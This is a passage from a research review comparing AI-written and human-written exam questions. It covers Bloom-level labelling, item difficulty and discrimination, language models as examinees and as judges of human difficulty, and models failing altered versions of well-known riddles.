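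This jump in level may be due more to how the questions were labelled than to the questions themselves. Wang and colleagues assigned levels to the original questions using a list of verbs, but to the new ones using three language models. Some models are known to overrate biomedical questions. If these three also rate questions higher than the verb list does, a new question would seem to be at a higher level even if it required the same work as the original. Labelling the originals with the same models would have tested this. On the social science questions, the automatic labels matched those of human experts only 46.58% of the time.

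The filter for usable questions is also biased against matches, because it removes questions that resemble the original too closely, but its instructions count a question on the same topic as new if it is at a different level. The filter removed a quarter of Qwen2.5-7B's questions under the first prompt. If all of those had kept the original level, the model's match rate would have been 55% instead of 40%, and naming the level would have improved it by only a few points.

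### When teachers assign the levels

Uçar and colleagues had teachers label the questions, and the mismatches were in the opposite direction. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B each wrote five questions on each of 30 physics texts for pupils aged 12 to 16, ten each in Basque, Spanish and English. All five prompts aimed at higher-order thinking. Three named a Bloom level, one asked for divergent questions, which have several acceptable answers, and one used Claim-Evidence-Reasoning, in which students support a claim with evidence and explain the connection.

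The teachers judged 77% of the 300 questions answerable and put 50.4% of those at Analyze or above. The table shows the distribution of labels for each prompt.

| What the prompt asked for | Remember or Understand | Apply | Analyze | Evaluate | Create |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyze | 49% | 13% | 36% | 2% | 0% |
| Evaluate | 25% | 10% | 25% | 39% | 0% |
| Create | 15% | 32% | 12% | 6% | 35% |
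| Claim-Evidence-Reasoning | 51% | 7% | 35% | 7% | 0% |
| Divergent questions | 13% | 17% | 17% | 42% | 11% |

When prompts named a Bloom level, the questions matched it 35% to 39% of the time, close to the match rates in the other experiment. Create is the highest level, so a question that misses it must fall below it. Requests for Analyze could miss in either direction, but 62% produced a question below that level and only 2% produced one above it.

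These labels are noisy too. Three teachers divided up the questions, and a fourth labelled 90 of them again. The two labels matched only 36.5% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.38, so a teacher could easily have assigned the wrong level to a question that fit the prompt. But random disagreement would not put nearly all the mismatches below the requested level. Either the models tend to write questions below that level, or the teachers rate questions lower than the people who write prompts expect.

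By Uçar and colleagues' counts, 65% of the answerable English questions were higher-order, compared with 43% in Spanish and 41% in Basque. The models may write simpler questions outside English, but each language had its own ten texts, so the difference could come from the texts.

In the two studies, model annotators often rated machine-written questions as too demanding, while teachers often rated them as not demanding enough. The teachers' view deserves more weight because they know the pupils, although only four teachers took part. Neither study tested a prompt that mentions no level or kind of thinking, so the claim about what models write by default remains open.

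### Comparing machines with human writers

Early audits with Bloom's taxonomy found a lot of recall in human tests too. Uçar and colleagues cite studies from 1967 and 1970 in which teachers' classroom questions often stayed at the lower levels. Hardly any questions in the Japanese IT exams went beyond Apply. By that standard, a set of machine-written questions with half at Analyze or above is demanding. The comparison is unfair to the examiners, though, because nobody had asked them to write as many higher-order questions as possible.

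A better test has the same raters label human and machine items written for the same purpose. *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* did this for an emergency medicine exam. The machine-written items tested Remember and Understand more often, while the human-written ones tested Apply and Analyze more often. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.003).

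In the nursing study, by contrast, ChatGPT's items received slightly higher ratings than the educators' items for cognitive level and scenario relevance. A preference for human or machine writers is unlikely to have affected these ratings much, because the educators correctly guessed who had written each item only 51.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

The contrast may come from how the questions were prepared. The nursing researchers refined and screened ChatGPT's questions before anyone rated them, and they present their result as support for supervised use of AI rather than for automatic generation. The emergency medicine questions seem to have had less editing. Of the machine-written questions, 14% were duplicates and 14% were at the wrong difficulty for the exam, compared with 7% and 1% of the human-written questions.

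The two studies, both in health professions, tentatively suggest that unedited machine-written questions ask for recall more often than an examiner's questions do, and that editing can remove the difference. An editor who selects demanding questions also contributes to this result.

### Are machine-written items easier?

*LLMs in the Classroom* (Witsken, Crk and Gultepe, 2025) found that ChatGPT's questions were harder than an instructor's in a third-year operating systems course. The instructor had written 32 multiple-choice questions for quizzes and exams, and ChatGPT wrote acceptable counterparts for 24 of them. Each of the 25 students received one version of each pair at random. Students averaged 0.83 on the instructor's questions and 0.74 on ChatGPT's.

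ChatGPT's questions were also closer to the textbook than the instructor's, with an average similarity of 0.21 against 0.14 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. If familiar textbook wording made questions easy, students would have done better on ChatGPT's questions, but they did not. Witsken and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's questions were harder or that students were more used to the instructor's style.

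The gap is less certain than it looks. The averages cover 459 answers to the instructor's questions but only 255 to ChatGPT's. Random assignment should make these counts similar, so the instructor's average probably includes the eight questions that had no ChatGPT counterpart. Those eight would need an average score of about 0.95 to explain the whole gap, which is unlikely but possible. The significance test (p < .01) also treats all 714 answers as independent, although they came from only 25 students.

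The experiment doesn't show whether ChatGPT's questions tested recall, because nobody labelled them by cognitive level. The instructor accepted only questions that seemed to need about as much effort as the originals. One accepted question asks how many disk operations it takes to find a file two folders deep if the record for the top folder is already in memory. This is clearly an Apply question, because the student has to trace how the system alternates between reading a folder's contents and fetching the next record, which takes six operations. The instructor rejected an earlier version that didn't specify whether the first record was in memory, because it had several defensible answers.

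Another classroom study found that machine-written and human-written questions were similarly difficult. *From Model to Classroom* (Leite, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, 2025) tested reading questions for Portuguese primary schools from four sources: a publisher, GPT-4o, the smaller model Gemma 2, and a two-step system in which one model wrote the question and Gemma 2 wrote the answer options. Eighteen experts reviewed 45 questions from each source without knowing who had written them.

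The publisher, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 each had 33 of 45 items pass the review, but the two-step system had only 25. Then 284 pupils answered the items that passed, and on average they got 23% of the publisher's items wrong, against 20% for the easiest machine-written set. The publisher's items also separated strong pupils from weak ones slightly better, but neither difference was significant.

Several studies of university exams have made the same comparison, and the table below shows them alongside the two classroom studies. Discrimination is 0 if strong and weak students do equally well on an item and negative if the weak ones do better. The single-best-answer figures come from *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions*, the anaesthesiology figures from *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* and the paediatrics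 figures from *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*.

| Test | Share correct, machine | Share correct, human | Discrimination, machine | Discrimination, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating systems | 0.74 | 0.83 | – | – |
| Portuguese reading (two-step system) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Single-best-answer questions | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
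| Anaesthesiology | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Paediatrics | – | – | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The differences in the share of correct answers are small and go in both directions. One further study, *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, did find a large difference, with machine-written items easier (p < .001) but no significant difference in discrimination. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that machine-written items are easier.

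The results for discrimination are more consistent, with human-written items scoring higher in every row that reports it, though only the paediatrics difference is significant. In that study, which tested 159 medical students, 56% of the machine-written items fell below the acceptable threshold of 0.20, compared with 26% of the human-written ones. Three machine-written items had negative discrimination, which is often a sign of a flaw such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key.

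The machine's five best paediatric items were nearly as good as the best human ones (0.44 against 0.49), but its five worst were far worse (−0.07 against 0.11). Reviewing items before use would probably remove many of the bad ones. In the Portuguese study, where items were reviewed before use, the gap was smaller for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 than for the two-step system in the table.

### When one model writes and labels the question

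Prompts for generating questions often ask the model to state each question's difficulty and cognitive level. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (An and Wang, 2026) tested difficulty labels in two undergraduate data science courses. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote 378 multiple-choice questions from lecture material, labelled in equal numbers as Easy, Medium and Hard. The instructors used 311 of them in class and collected 7,888 answers from 54 students.

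The models' difficulty labels correlated at 0.90 with the Bloom levels the models assigned. Questions labeled Easy were mostly recall and those labeled Hard were mostly analysis. But the share of students who got a question wrong correlated at only 0.06 with its difficulty label and 0.02 with its Bloom level. Questions with harder labels were longer, had longer answer options and contained more numbers, so An and Wang suggest that the labels reflect how a question is written.

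The near-zero correlations partly reflect how easy the questions were. The students who answered got about 70% of them right, so there was little difficulty left to predict. More importantly, a weak correlation with difficulty doesn't show that the Bloom levels are wrong. The 0.90 is more informative, because a model that nearly always rates recall questions easy and analysis questions hard is not rating two separate properties. It would probably rate the Treaty of Roskilde question easy.

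Model-written difficulty labels can be informative. In the Portuguese study, pupils missed 31% of the items that GPT-4o had rated in the harder half of its own set, and 13% of those in the easier half. The study also has some indirect evidence on cognitive demand, because Leite and colleagues connect causal questions, which often begin with "why", to higher levels of Bloom's taxonomy. Experts rated these questions as harder than questions about characters (2.71 against 2.07 on a five-point scale). Pupils missed 24% of the causal questions and 17% of the character questions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The experts may have noticed that causal questions demand more, and the pupils may have found the extra work manageable.

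### How a benchmark pipeline steers the level

Benchmark builders can control question generation much more tightly than a single prompt allows. FLAME, for example, turns textbook chapters into multiple-choice questions (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026, *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*). Islam and colleagues used it to make 1,854 questions on machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance, for about $515 in model fees.

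FLAME combines a cognitive level with a difficulty setting and allows only some pairs:

- Remember can only be easy.
- Understand can be easy or medium.
- Apply can be easy, medium or hard.
- Analyze, Evaluate and Create can be medium or hard.

In early trials, nearly all the easy and medium questions involved straightforward tasks, such as recalling a definition, and did little to separate strong models from weak ones. Islam and colleagues therefore kept only the hard settings for Apply, Analyze, Evaluate and Create, all of which they count as higher-order.

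Questions that a model wrote straight from a chapter were often only superficially related to the material. FLAME instead writes the solution first. Gemini 3.1 Pro summarises the chapter and maps how its ideas depend on one another. It then plans a solution of at least four to six connected steps, each applying a concept or method from the chapter to an earlier result. The plan must also include at least one tempting but wrong line of reasoning. Gemini then writes a question that this solution answers, with four specific options and "None of the above". The wrong options come from plausible mistakes, such as leaving out a step.

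Gemini edits the draft to add missing assumptions, cut unnecessary words and remove references to the textbook. Claude Opus 4.6, another company's model, checks that every step of the solution holds and that exactly one option is correct. At the end, Claude accepts or rejects the question, partly on whether its cognitive demand matches the requested Bloom level. Gemini can revise a rejected question up to three times.

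The solution-first method is good reason to think the questions require more than recall, because a solver who remembers a definition still has several steps to carry out. FLAME also leaves out the textbooks' own exercises, so models are less likely to have seen the questions in training. Islam and colleagues tested for memorised questions by hiding one of the wrong options and asking three leading models to guess it. The models succeeded much less often than on older benchmarks.

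However, the rule about pairs builds the supposed link between demand and difficulty into the benchmark. It excludes hard recall, such as the treaty date, and easy analysis, such as the missing biscuits. In a set generated from all the allowed pairs, higher levels would look harder even if a question's level had no effect on its difficulty.

### Do the items demand what their labels say?

FLAME's main evidence that each question has the right level is a final check, which almost every question passes. The check covered 2,014 candidate questions. At Apply, Analyze and Evaluate, 96% to 98% of attempts passed, compared with 80% at Create. After repairs, Claude rejected only eight questions, all at Create.

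These high pass rates don't amount to independent agreement, because Claude only judges whether a question fits the requested level. Agreement is much easier to reach this way than when annotators choose freely among the levels. The Basque teachers and the RouterArena volunteers, who chose freely, agreed far less often.

Using two models is better than having one write, label and filter its own questions, because relying on one company's model could hide shared mistakes. But FLAME doesn't fully separate the models' roles. According to the appendix, Claude also repairs questions during the earlier solution check, so some of the questions it judges at the end contain its own work. The two models may also share biases, since both are language models.

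A PhD graduate in machine learning and a PhD student in finance checked random samples of the questions, spending about 24 minutes on each question. They found wrong answers in 3 of 100 machine learning questions and in none of 102 finance questions. They also judged the questions' difficulty, which ranged from easy to hard even though every question was labeled "hard". If the difficulty labels were unreliable, the level labels could be too, but nobody asked the experts to check them.

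The multiple-choice format is a particular problem for Create. Each question's planned solution must lead to a single correct option, so the solver selects a result instead of producing one, as in BloomBench. Even a question about designing an investment portfolio only requires working out which of four designs meets the conditions, which is Apply, Analyze or Evaluate. Claude rejected more questions at Create than at any other level, but its standard can't have been strict if 98% eventually passed.

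Islam and colleagues also report that models' accuracy doesn't consistently fall from Apply to Create. This would happen if all four labels covered much the same kind of question, though it doesn't prove the labels wrong. Such overlap is plausible because every question combines several connected steps from one chapter.

A more convincing test would take little extra effort. The experts already work through each sampled question, so they could also assign it a level without seeing the requested one. The sample should include some human-written questions and some that FLAME generated at Remember and Understand, so that the experts can't assume every question is higher-order. If the experts could tell recall questions from the rest but mixed up Apply, Analyze, Evaluate and Create, the results would still support the claim that the benchmark tests more than recall, but its separate scores for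 those four levels would mean little.

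## Are questions that people find hard also hard for models?

Difficulty for people only partly matches difficulty for models. When researchers compare models' performance with the results of real exams, the best correlations mostly fall between 0.35 and 0.6. Correlations with labels such as school grade are often close to zero. It is hard to tell how far people and models differ, because such labels are poor measures of human difficulty, and the strongest models make too few mistakes to show which questions they find hard.

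Most studies use Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the items from easiest to hardest, once for each group, and measures how well the two rankings match. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. A correlation of 0.45 may sound high, but it allows many mistakes. If someone picks two items at random, a ranking with that correlation identifies the one that people find harder about 65% of the time, and guessing would do so 50% of the time. (The 65% assumes that both sets of difficulties are roughly normally distributed.)

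### Ways to compare people and models

The most direct method is to give the same items to people and models and correlate the two groups' failure rates on each item. This shows whether the people and models tested find the same items hard, but the result may not hold for others. It can't explain why the groups differ, and chance errors lower the correlation if either group is small or rarely fails.

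Researchers can also fit an IRT model to each group's answers and correlate the two sets of difficulty estimates. This helps when examinees answered different items, because IRT adjusts for the ability of those who answered each one. If everyone answered every item, the simplest IRT model gives the same rank correlation as failure rates, because it puts the items in the same order. A correlation also doesn't reflect differences in overall difficulty, so it could be high even if every item were far easier for models than for people.

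Researchers can also ask a model to judge how hard people will find an item, then compare its judgements with people's actual results. This tests how well the model predicts human difficulty rather than which items are hard for the model. A model could answer every item correctly and still predict where students go wrong, as a good teacher can.

### An early comparison with 27 people

Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models*, tested 27 people and 240 language models on the same items. Each item has two sentences, and the examinee decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers deliberately made the models unequal, leaving some untrained.

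The table shows the correlations for the 183 models that were transformers, the design behind today's large language models. Each category has 15 items.

| Category | Failure rates (rank correlation) | IRT difficulties (ordinary correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | −0.28 | 0.08 |
| Prepositional phrases | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Word meanings | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Quantifiers, such as "all" and "some" | 0.57 | 0.61 |
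| "And", "or" and "if" | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Reasoning about time and numbers | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| World knowledge | 0.79 | 0.52 |

Both columns come from the same answers, and the simplest IRT model should rank the items in the same order as their failure rates. The columns probably differ because the correlations in the second use the difficulty estimates themselves rather than their ranks, so a few extreme items can change the result.

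Several of these correlations are much higher than any in the later exam studies, but with 15 items, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance. Laverghetta and colleagues also chose the categories in which training had improved the models most, so the results may not hold for other kinds of question.

People answered more than 90% of the negation items correctly, while the models answered 55% correctly. Human scores this high make it hard to rank the items by how difficult people find them. If 27 people take an item and 90% get it right, only about three fail, so one or two careless answers can move it from the easy end of the ranking to the hard end.

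### The ceiling effect

The same problem arises when a model answers nearly everything correctly, and it can hide even perfect agreement between human and model difficulty. Suppose a test has 100 items, 20 at each of five difficulties (−2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on the IRT scale), and these difficulties are the same for people and models. The basic IRT formula then gives each model's chance of failing each item.

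| Model's ability | Fails the easiest items | Fails the middle items | Fails the hardest items | Average score | Correlation between difficulty and failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 50 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 27% | 91 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 98.5 | 0.13 |

The correlation falls from 0.56 to 0.13 even though the order of difficulty never changes. The strongest model fails only one or two items on a typical test. On about one test in five it fails none, so the correlation can't be calculated. If it fails exactly one item, the correlation is 0.14 when that item is among the 20 hardest and 0 when it is among the middle 20.

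The model is still about 50 times as likely to fail one of the hardest items as one of the easiest, so its probabilities of failure follow the order of difficulty. Scoring a single answer per item as right or wrong shows almost none of this. Researchers can recover more of it by measuring the probability the model gives to the correct answer, or by combining results from many models of different ability.

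A very weak model that guesses on every item fails hard and easy ones equally often, so its results don't show which items are harder.

### Thousands of models and human labels

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used results from thousands of models, which makes a ceiling effect much less likely. They asked whether training a model on easy items improves it on hard ones, or the reverse. Earlier studies, which often used human labels of difficulty, had disagreed, and Kordi and colleagues suspected that the labels were part of the cause.

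Researchers used models' answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark results, to estimate each item's difficulty with the simplest item response theory (IRT) model. They sorted each benchmark's items by difficulty into ten equal bins, trained models on one bin and tested them on the others. Training helped mostly on bins of similar difficulty, and sometimes made models worse on distant ones.

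The difficulty estimates hardly depend on which of the leaderboard's models they come from. Estimates from random subsets of a quarter of the models put the items in almost exactly the same order (rank correlations of at least 0.998). Newer models not used for the estimates also did worse as the bins got harder.

Kordi and colleagues then compared these estimates with what they call human-based measures of difficulty. The table gives the rank correlations they report in words or numbers.

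| Benchmark | Items | Models | Correlation with human-based measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 1,170 | 5,611 | Weak and positive for all measures |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge exams) | 12,032 | 4,359 | Mostly none or negative; −0.28 for answer length |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,319 | 5,870 | 0.49 for number of reasoning steps |
| MATH (competition maths) | 1,324 | 4,437 | 0.56 for answer length; −0.08 for number of steps |
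| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed puzzles) | 5,250 | 4,354 | 0.42 for question length |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 756 | 4,433 | −0.13 for answer length |

One caption in their appendix describes the correlations with answer length as consistently negative, which contradicts the figure for MATH. The figure for the number of steps in MATH may be low because the leaderboard used only problems from the benchmark's hardest level, leaving out easier ones that would have widened the range.

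Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a task difficult for models differs from what people consider hard. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because none of the measures records how many people failed an item:

- **School grade** shows when pupils meet a topic. Kordi and colleagues give an eighth-grade question about dams, which fell in the easiest tenth for models, as an example of disagreement. But nothing shows that eighth-graders found it hard.
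- **Expert ratings** show how hard an item looks, and experts can be wrong about what students will fail, as the Portuguese reading study suggested.
- **Bloom levels and Depth of Knowledge**, which an earlier team had assigned to the ARC items, describe cognitive demand rather than difficulty.
- **Length and number of steps** are properties of the text and its solution. They count as human-based only because people use them as signs of difficulty.

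Kordi and colleagues also find that these measures don't consistently correlate with each other, so they can't all be good measures of human difficulty.

Coarse labels also limit the correlation. MMLU-Pro labels some items as high school and others as college. If 10% of a benchmark's items were high-school items, and models found every one of them easier than every college item, the rank correlation would be only 0.52, even though the labels would be as accurate as two categories allow.

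Wrong answer keys are a smaller problem. They can make an item look hard because correct answers are marked as wrong. Kordi and colleagues found five such items in the hardest bin of GSM8K, less than 4% of that bin, which is too few to explain the results.

The study therefore shows that benchmark builders can't rely on grades or text length to predict which items models will fail. To show that models and people find different items hard, researchers need data on which items people failed.

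### Models as examinees on medical exams

Exam boards have data on how hard examinees find each question but rarely publish it. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) used 667 retired items from the USMLE, the American licensing exam for doctors, and 528 items from the PANCE, the equivalent exam for physician assistants. The USMLE items came with the share of examinees who answered each correctly, and the PANCE items with difficulties from an item response theory (IRT) model.

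Xiong and colleagues gave the items to thirteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each item, they recorded whether the model answered correctly, the probability it assigned to the correct option, its overall uncertainty across the options, and the gap in probability between the two most likely options.

The table shows how strongly two of these measures correlate with human difficulty for six of the models. The figures are absolute values of rank correlations on each dataset's training split.

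| Model | Parameters (billions) | USMLE, probability | USMLE, right or wrong | PANCE, probability | PANCE, right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 121 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 117 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
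| Mistral 7B | 7 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Across the 13 models and two exams, the probability of the correct option was more informative than whether the model answered correctly in 21 of 26 cases. This is expected from the ceiling example, because a model can answer two items correctly but be much less sure of one. Four of the five exceptions came from Nemotron and GPT-OSS models, possibly because the researchers measured reasoning models' probabilities after the models had written out their thoughts. By then a model may have settled on one option, so its probabilities would add little information beyond its answer.

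Mistral Small 3.1 gave the best results on the USMLE and Llama 3.1 70B gave the best on the PANCE, so the largest models weren't the most informative. Total size is only a rough guide to ability, though, because Nemotron 3 Super and GPT-OSS 120B use only about 13 billion and 5 billion of their parameters, respectively, for each token.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that a useful examinee has to be capable enough for its errors to follow item difficulty, but also has to make enough errors, or be unsure often enough, to show a pattern. They cite a 2026 study by Acquaye and colleagues, in which models with weaker mathematical ability matched real students' results better than stronger ones did. The explanation is plausible, but the medical results don't fully fit it. Nemotron 3 Super reached 0.28 on one exam and 0.06 on the other, so the subject or the type of item probably matters too.

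Another approach is to treat a set of models as a class of students. Xiong and colleagues report that Park and colleagues did this in 2024 for questions from a database course, and that the difficulties estimated from the models' answers had a Pearson correlation of 0.35 with those from real students.

### Models as judges of human difficulty

Xiong and colleagues also asked six of the models to judge the items, this time showing them the correct answers. In one version, a model rated an item from 0 to 100 according to how many examinees would fail it. In the other, it chose which of two items more examinees would fail.

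Every item appeared in at least 40 comparisons, and the models judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If a model's two judgments disagreed, the pair counted as a draw. The researchers used a Bradley–Terry model to turn the wins and losses into one difficulty score per item. Bradley–Terry works like the basic IRT formula with a second item in place of the examinee, so the chance that one item wins depends on the difference between the two items' scores.

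Pairwise judgements matched human difficulty better than ratings on a scale in 11 of 12 cases. For the best judge, Gemma 4 31B, the correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.42 on the USMLE and from 0.41 to 0.44 on the PANCE. Xiong and colleagues think this is because rating an item on a scale requires knowing how able the examinees are, while comparing two items only requires deciding which is harder for them.

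Gemma 4 chose the same item in both orders for 83% of the USMLE pairs, and it was correct on 67% of those. Its predecessor, Gemma 3 27B, was almost as consistent, at 81%, but was correct only 57% of the time.

Xiong and colleagues then combined the best signals with simple features, such as question length, to predict the difficulty of items they had held back. The test sets have 201 USMLE items and 158 PANCE items.

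| What the prediction uses | USMLE | PANCE |
|---|---|---|
| Simple features only | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Simple features and pairwise judgements | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Simple features and answers as examinee | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| All three | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 5, rating each item on the scale | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The best of 43 entries to a 2024 competition on the same USMLE items had reached only 0.25. Claude Opus 5, a leading commercial model from Anthropic, did about as well with a single rating as the open models combined. Adding a model's own answers to its judgements may help, but the gains of 0.02 and 0.03 could be due to chance.

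Some of the models may have been trained on the USMLE items, which have been public since 2024. The PANCE difficulties weren't public, and the results there were similar, so memorised data is a less likely explanation.

### Getting the order right but the level wrong

A judge can rank items by difficulty reasonably well and still be badly wrong about how hard they are. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, asked ten models to rate the difficulty, from 1 to 10, of 1,031 questions from the ENEM, Brazil's national exam at the end of secondary school, and compared the ratings with official IRT difficulties converted to the same scale.

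All ten models underestimated how hard the questions were on average. OpenAI's o3 rated them about three points too low, GPT-4o about 1.8, and most of the others about one. An evaluator can correct this error by adding a constant to all of a model's ratings, which leaves the ranking of the questions unchanged.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rank correlation over the whole exam, at 0.37. Some combinations of model and prompt reached 0.40 to 0.45 within one subject, but Brant and colleagues picked these out from 76 combinations after seeing the results, so a new test would probably find lower correlations.

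Their results also show why the size of a judge's errors is a poor guide to its usefulness. Giving every question the average difficulty would produce a typical error of 1.19 points, smaller than any model's, but those ratings couldn't distinguish easy questions from hard ones. The small Llama 3.2 model had the lowest error of the ten models, 1.40 points, but also the lowest correlation, 0.10, because most of its ratings were close to the middle.

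The models were at a disadvantage because they received the questions in English translation, with written descriptions replacing the pictures that 38% of the questions contained. In mathematics, Brazilian students found questions with pictures easier than those without, while the models rated the two kinds about equally difficult. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that had six models write questions, report in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* that newer models are not necessarily better at judging question difficulty. They used 1,443 reading and writing items from an American college admission test, each officially labelled easy, medium or hard. Several GPT models labelled the 217 items in the test set. The table compares three of these models on the 65 hard items and gives their overall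 agreement with the official labels. The kappa values are quadratically weighted.

| Model | Hard items labelled easy | Labelled medium | Labelled hard | Weighted kappa, all items | Rank correlation, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 52% | 43% | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 43% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57% | 38% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Wang, Jiao and colleagues attribute the newer models' results to a "curse of knowledge", meaning that a model has trouble simulating failure on an item that it solves easily. Consistent with this, GPT-5 labelled items best at its lowest reasoning setting, with a kappa of 0.41, which fell to about 0.2 at the medium and high settings.

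The table also shows that GPT-5 could partly tell harder items from easier ones. It called 181 of the 217 items easy and only 36 medium, but 28 of those 36 were hard. Its kappa is so low mainly because it rated nearly everything too easy, as o3 did with the Brazilian questions. This is consistent with Claude Opus 5's good result on the medical items, where Xiong and colleagues told their judges that the items were spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest. That gives a model a reference point that the words "easy", "medium" and "hard" lack.

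Telling a model to answer as a weak student makes it label items as harder. On the 1,338 items without figures, this instruction raised GPT-5's kappa from 0.14 to 0.43. It made GPT-4.1's labels much more accurate for hard items but less accurate for easy ones, so overall agreement rose only from 0.34 to 0.39. Most other models gained little or nothing.

ConvBERT, a much smaller language model that the researchers trained on about a thousand items with known difficulty, had the best result in the study. Its kappa was 0.63, slightly higher than GPT-4.1's. A model trained on students' results for similar items depends less on inferring what they will find hard.

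### Predicting which items separate strong students from weak ones

Test makers need to know an item's discrimination as well as its difficulty. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict discrimination, measured as the correlation between getting an item right and the student's total score. The study used 793 reading items from Cambridge English exams at four levels, from intermediate to near-native.

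They first asked 42 models to estimate each item's discrimination directly, under four prompts. One prompt was neutral, and the other three told the model to act as a test-taker of low, medium or high proficiency. Among items from the same exam level, the typical rank correlation between the estimates and the real values was 0.01. The best of the 168 combinations of model and prompt reached 0.17.

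Chen and colleagues then had the models take the test without the answer key. They treated each combination of model and prompt as one student, and checked whether the students who got an item right also did well on the other items of that level. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.23 with the real values, which is low but close to the 0.25 reached by predicting from the items' real difficulty for human examinees.

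Nearly all of this signal came from differences between models. The correlation was 0.21 across the 42 models with only the neutral prompt, but averaged −0.01 for a single model under all four prompts. The prompts failed to make models perform like weaker and stronger students. Models told to be highly proficient scored only 0.6 percentage points higher on average than those told to have low proficiency, and only eight of the 42 scored in the intended order. Xiong and colleagues cite a similar finding by Li and colleagues, who tested more than 20 models and found that strong ones were especially bad at suppressing their knowledge.

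This also limits what IRT can show when all the examinees are models. It can estimate which items separate strong models from weak ones, but a weak model isn't necessarily like a weak student. In the Cambridge items, the wrong options that attracted many models tended to attract many people too, with a correlation of 0.32. Models and people agreed less on which wrong options drew weaker examinees rather than stronger ones, with a correlation of only 0.09.

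Chen and colleagues suggest using the estimates to decide which items experts should review first. If experts checked the 20% of items with the lowest estimated discrimination, they would find 41% of all items whose real discrimination is 0.2 or less. About three in four of the items they checked would have a real discrimination above 0.2.

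## What makes a question hard for a model but easy for a person, or the reverse?

Models and people agree only partly on which questions are hard, and experiments have traced some of the disagreement to specific causes. Models often fail questions that are easy for people but resemble a well-known puzzle with a different answer, require many small steps, or depend on looking closely at a picture. People have more trouble than models with obscure facts and the hardest exam mathematics.

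### Well-known questions with a changed answer

A language model learns by predicting text, so when a riddle appears on many websites, the model learns to connect its wording with the published answer. This helps when a benchmark contains the riddle unchanged, but hurts when somebody has altered the riddle so that the published answer is wrong.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Riddle Riddle* by changing a few words in each of 30 riddles from the internet to remove the trick. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy arrives on Friday, spends three days in town and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the changed version, he leaves on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday comes three days after Friday.

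| Examinees | Original riddles | Riddles without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| 100 people | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there. To check for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76).

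The comparison in the first column of the table is uneven because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, but the models had probably read most of the riddles. The second column is fairer, although none of the models used extended reasoning.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment that included reasoning models. They made 97 well-known puzzles trivial with small edits. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the puzzle asks whether they can all become the same colour. They can't. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes to this version, but it used the algebra from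 the original proof and never mentioned the pairing.

For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers also reworded the trivial version, for example with football fans who switch teams instead of chameleons.

| Model | 97 puzzles, original | 97 puzzles, trivial | 64 puzzles, original | 64 puzzles, trivial | 64 puzzles, trivial and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 20% | 58% | 33% | 52% |
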